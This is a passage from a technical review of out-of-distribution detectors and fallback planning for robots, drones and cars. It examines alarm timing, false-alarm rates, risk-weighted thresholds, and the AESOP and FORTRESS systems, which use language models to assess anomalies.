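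A detection rate estimated from fleet data depends on the assumptions that something other than the detector reveals its misses and that future hazards resemble past ones. The second assumption becomes less plausible as roads and vehicles change. The CUBICS calculation makes the effect of such changes harder to see because it weights old and new observations equally, so a long record of success could hide a recent decline.

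Fleet records can support a more modest estimate. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a fleet recorded a million encounters and 20 kinds of object appeared only once, about 20 of the next million encounters would be of new kinds, as long as conditions stayed the same. This would help a developer estimate how often out-of-scope inputs occur, which Kläs and colleagues leave partly to expert judgement. It would not show how many of those 20 the detector would catch.

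## Does an alarm come early enough and lead to a safe state?

A correct alarm can fail to prevent harm if it comes too late or the fallback is unsafe, so a developer needs to know more than how many of the new kinds of object a detector would catch. If the detector raises many false alarms, its operators may raise the threshold until it stops catching hazards.

### Alarms that came too late

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) studied alarm timing with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box from a table and moves it to a target. They trained the arm's controller by reinforcement learning and then froze it. In 100 familiar episodes, where only the positions of the box and target varied, the arm succeeded 99 times. It never dropped the box dangerously, which they define as dropping it to the floor or from more than 10 cm onto the table.

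They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes. They doubled the box's dimensions, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, started it near the edge of the table, or made it slide at 25 cm per second. Depending on the change, between 12 and 68 of the 100 episodes included a dangerous drop. Counting only successes would have missed some of these drops. With the heavy box, the arm succeeded in 82 episodes but had a dangerous drop in 30, so at least 12 successful episodes included one.

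Haider and colleagues tested three detectors. S-KNN measures how far the current positions and movements are from those in the training data. An LSTM, a network that processes sequences, predicts the next several states and measures its error. PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and the arm's action, so it reacts when the box responds unexpectedly.

All three did well by the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90 when every time step in a changed episode counted as novel. To test whether the alarms would have helped, the researchers set each threshold to accept 99% of familiar time steps and looked for the last moment when an alarm could have prevented each drop.

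They found this moment by replaying the episode from exactly the same starting conditions. In the first replay, they stopped the arm one step before the drop. If the drop still happened, they replayed the episode and stopped the arm one step earlier, repeating this until stopping it prevented the drop. An alarm counted as in time only if it came before that moment.

| Change | Dangerous drops | Preventable by stopping | Average steps needed | S-KNN in time | LSTM in time | PEDM in time |
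|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Box near edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 18% | 32% | 29% |

Averaged over the five changes, the detectors gave an alarm in time for 52%, 55% and 65% of the drops. AUROC can be misleading. For example, S-KNN had an AUROC of 0.97 with the sphere, but its alarm came too late or not at all for 42% of the drops. The heavy box was difficult because the detectors received only positions and movements, so it looked normal until the arm touched it.

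Stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops with the moving box, since a motionless arm probably can't keep a sliding box from falling off the table. Even a perfect detector would not have prevented the other 41 drops, although a fallback that caught the box might have.

The reported detection rates appear to count these unpreventable drops as misses. With the moving box, for example, the LSTM's 32% matches 22 of all 68 drops, but no whole number of the 27 preventable ones. If so, even a perfect detector would have averaged only 84%. Of the 151 preventable drops across all five changes, S-KNN gave an alarm in time for about 60%, the LSTM for 72% and PEDM for 81%. The detectors were therefore better than the averages suggest, and the fallback was part of the problem.

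The replay method may also overcount successes, because it treats every alarm before the last useful moment as a success, and an alarm can come too early for a particular fallback. If the arm stops after gripping a sliding box, it may hold the box in place, but if it stops earlier, the box may slide past.

### Alarms about harmless changes

The average false-positive rates were 85% for S-KNN, 84% for the LSTM and 81% for PEDM. Haider and colleagues say only that they calculated false positives "in the opposite way" to the successful alarms. They apparently counted changed episodes without a dangerous drop and left out the familiar ones. If familiar episodes had counted, S-KNN's 100% rate with the moving box would mean that it raised an alarm in all of them, and its rate with the heavy box could not have been as low as 40%.

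If so, most of these alarms correctly identified a change that turned out to be harmless, and they don't show that the arm would stop in over 80% of ordinary episodes. Ordinary episodes would still cause some false alarms, because each threshold rejects about 1% of familiar time steps. If an episode lasted 50 steps and the errors were independent, about 40% of ordinary episodes would include at least one false alarm.

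Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too sensitive and does not accurately indicate whether a novel situation is dangerous. Their results don't establish a general detection rate, because they tested only one simulated task and, as they concede, a change is no longer a true "unknown unknown" once a researcher has defined it.

### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for a single image can be unworkable over an hour. A car camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 1% per image gives 360 false alarms an hour. If the car meets a dangerous unfamiliar object once every 100 hours, it will have about 36,000 false alarms for each such object.

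Operators would probably raise the threshold. To have only one false alarm an hour, they would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.003% per image. A detection rate measured at the old threshold would no longer apply, and the detection rate at the new threshold could be much lower.

*Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) examines this trade-off using 40 test runs with a small wheeled robot approaching an obstacle. It uses the recorded detection scores to estimate where the robot would have stopped at different thresholds. A lower threshold made the robot stop further from the obstacle on average, which reduced the projected number of collisions. It also made the robot stop when there was no risk of a collision, and at a threshold of zero the robot would never move.

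### What combining images gains and costs

Requiring several suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1% of images, the chance that a run of three starts at any given image is about one in a million. That reduces 360 false alarms an hour to about one every 28 hours.

In practice, false alarms in consecutive images are not independent, because a shadow that triggers the detector in one image will probably trigger it in the next. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but a false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing in the following image. The three-image rule would then leave about 46 separate false alarms an hour.

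The rule also delays correct alarms. If a car travels at speed $v$, brakes at a constant rate $a$ and first sees an obstacle at distance $D$, the time available before it must start braking is

$$t = \frac{D - v^2/(2a)}{v} .$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the obstacle first comes into view at 40 m, the car has 15 m, or 0.75 seconds, before it must brake. The camera takes eight images in that time, counting the first.

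Suppose the detector recognises the obstacle in 60% of images, independently each time. If one suspicious image is enough to raise the alarm, it comes in time in more than 99.9% of encounters. If the system needs three in a row, the alarm comes in time in only about 60% of encounters.

Cai and Koutsoukos's rain detectors combined ten to twenty p-values. Waiting for even ten successive images would take 0.9 seconds, which is too long in the braking example. Reconstructing one image several times avoids the wait, but it doesn't provide the clearer view of an obstacle that later images would give as the car gets closer.

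### Choosing the threshold by system risk

Developers can choose a detector and its threshold by considering the harm from each kind of failure. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, do this for a simulated car that brakes if either its object detector finds an obstacle or its OOD detector raises an alarm. They give a failure to brake for a hazard a severity of 3, because it can cause a head-on collision, and needless braking a severity of 1, because another car may hit this one from behind. The risk is

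$$R = 3\,P(\text{hazard, no braking}) + P(\text{braking, no hazard}) .$$

For example, a low threshold might give a 2% chance of failing to brake and a 5% chance of braking needlessly, while a high threshold gives 4% and 1%. If failing to brake is three times as severe as braking needlessly, the weighted risks are 0.11 and 0.13, so the developer should choose the low threshold. If both failures were equally severe, the risks would be 0.07 and 0.05, and the high threshold would be better. SMIRK's designers worried more about needless braking, so they would probably use different weights.

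Yuhas and Easwaran also include delay in the calculation. Their object detector and OOD detector take turns on the same small graphics processor, and the system discards any result that takes longer than 250 milliseconds. Larger images make obstacles easier to recognise but take longer to process. A slow OOD detector can prevent the object detector from finishing in time, so adding one could make the car less safe.

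The study used simulated city driving with ten levels of added rain and treated anything above 10% rain as OOD, because the object detector's performance began to decline at that level. An automated search then chose the image sizes, the thresholds and the type of OOD detector, under the constraint that the complete system use no more processing time on average than the best object detector alone.

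| System | Images per second | Risk | Share of processing time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 4 | 0.634 | 93% |
| With OOD detector | 4 | 0.210 | 92% |
| With OOD detector | 3 | 0.274 | 66% |

At four images a second, risk fell from 0.634 to 0.210, a relative reduction of about two-thirds. Yuhas and Easwaran describe this as a 42.3% reduction, which is the absolute difference in percentage points.

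The search chose smaller images for the object detector to leave time for the OOD detector. It rejected OOD detectors that reconstruct the whole image, as SMIRK's autoencoder does, because they missed too many deadlines. The chosen OOD detector runs only the half of the network that compresses the image. Allowing more time per image did not reduce the risk further, and no design met the requirements at five images a second.

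These results are good evidence that developers should choose the two components together, but the winning design would be hard to use on a road. More than half of its remaining risk came from needless braking. Since needless braking has a severity of 1, the system must have done it on more than 10% of the images, or at least once every 2.5 seconds on average. The rate might be much lower in ordinary weather, because eight of the ten rain levels counted as OOD.

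The risk calculation also needs the probability of each failure in operation. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that their result is valid only if unusual cases have the same distribution in the data as on the road, and that this may be impossible to guarantee for real data. Their method therefore suits known hazards such as rain better than unknown ones.

### Keeping safe options open while a language model decides

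A false alarm would matter less if the system could slow down briefly and check whether the unfamiliar object was dangerous. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a system, AESOP. It combines a fast detector with a slower large language model (LLM) that can distinguish some harmless novelties from dangerous ones.

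The fast detector converts a written description of the scene into an embedding, a vector that represents the description's meaning. It compares the embedding with those of scenes in which the robot has operated safely, and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. On the computer used for the drone tests, describing and embedding a scene took about 0.05 seconds. After an alarm, the LLM decides whether the robot should continue or use one of several recovery options, such as landing in a field.

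While the robot waits for the answer, it may fly past the point from which it could still reach the field. AESOP therefore plans a route to each available recovery area and requires all the routes to begin in the same way. If $u^i_{t+k}$ is the control input in route $i$ after $k$ time steps, and the LLM needs at most $K$ steps, the planner requires

$$u^i_{t+k} = u^j_{t+k} \quad\text{for all routes } i, j \text{ and all } k \le K .$$

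The drone can follow this shared beginning without committing to one option, but doing so usually slows it down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen area within a fixed time if it starts with at least one feasible route and the LLM answers within the limit.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the area chosen by the LLM every time. A planner that kept recovery routes available but did not allow for the LLM's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a route only after receiving the LLM's answer succeeded in 15%.

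However, the simulation assumed that the LLM would answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed two LLMs reasoning step by step, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.10 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.88 seconds. A developer can allow more time, but the drone then has to keep its fallbacks available for longer, which may require it to fly more slowly. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether the system could choose a fallback automatically when the LLM takes too long.

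The 100% figure also doesn't show that the LLM chose correctly. In a separate test with written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time about whether the aircraft needed a fallback. It missed 11% of the dangerous scenes and recommended a fallback for 10% of the harmless ones. The models tested are older, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the LLM prevented a needless fallback by letting the drone continue its landing. The LLM's check helps only if alarms are infrequent enough for the drone to make progress. In simulated driving, one image-based version of the fast detector had a false-positive rate of 5%. The rate rose to 57% when the stored images left out the routes on which the researchers had placed unusual objects, because the detector was reacting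 to unfamiliar streets as well as to hazards.

### Finding a safe place to stop

AESOP relies on people or separate software to specify the recovery areas. In an unfamiliar place, the planned landing field may be full of people. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FORTRESS, which looks for safe places during normal operation so that a plan can be ready soon after an alarm.

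For a drone over a city, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers describe a general fallback, such as landing on an empty flat roof.
2. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible roofs in the camera image. This takes about 5.8 seconds.
3. Another model lists broad dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes between about 4 and 16 seconds depending on the model.
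4. The system uses descriptions of safe scenes to set a threshold for how closely a new description may resemble each danger.
5. After an alarm, it checks the surroundings against these thresholds in about 0.01 seconds and plans a route in an average of 1.28 seconds.

The list of dangers is meant to be much shorter than a list of hazardous objects. Ganai and colleagues argue that most dangerous scenes fall into a limited number of general kinds. For example, a person or a ladder near a walking robot is not necessarily a danger, but a person on a ladder is close in meaning to "worker injury". The system can recognise this combination without having encountered such an accident.

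With data from a real walking robot, the best version recognised 82% of unsafe descriptions and 98% of safe ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 90%. Two other language-embedding models reached only 66% and 73%. When asked directly, the LLM GPT-4o answered in about half a second but reached only 64%. The reasoning model o3-mini reached 87% but took 3.2 seconds.

In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS produced successful plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. An adapted version of AESOP sometimes planned routes near people or a fire engine, because its planner avoided physical obstacles but did not recognise other dangers. Another planner kept the same distance from every detected object and often found no route. FORTRESS also found no route when every roof was unsafe, so a good planner doesn't guarantee that a safe fallback exists.

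These tests start after an alarm, so they don't measure whether the detector would notice the hazard. The average planning time is also longer than the 0.75 seconds available in the braking example. A car could brake at once and plan where to stop while slowing down, but only if braking is safe. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles and moving destinations, such as a gap in traffic, to future work.

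FORTRESS still depends on cameras and object detectors to find a safe roof. If a damaged lens triggers the alarm, the system may have to check the landing site through the same lens. A safer fallback might use roofs the system found before the damage, or a second sensor to check whether they are still empty.
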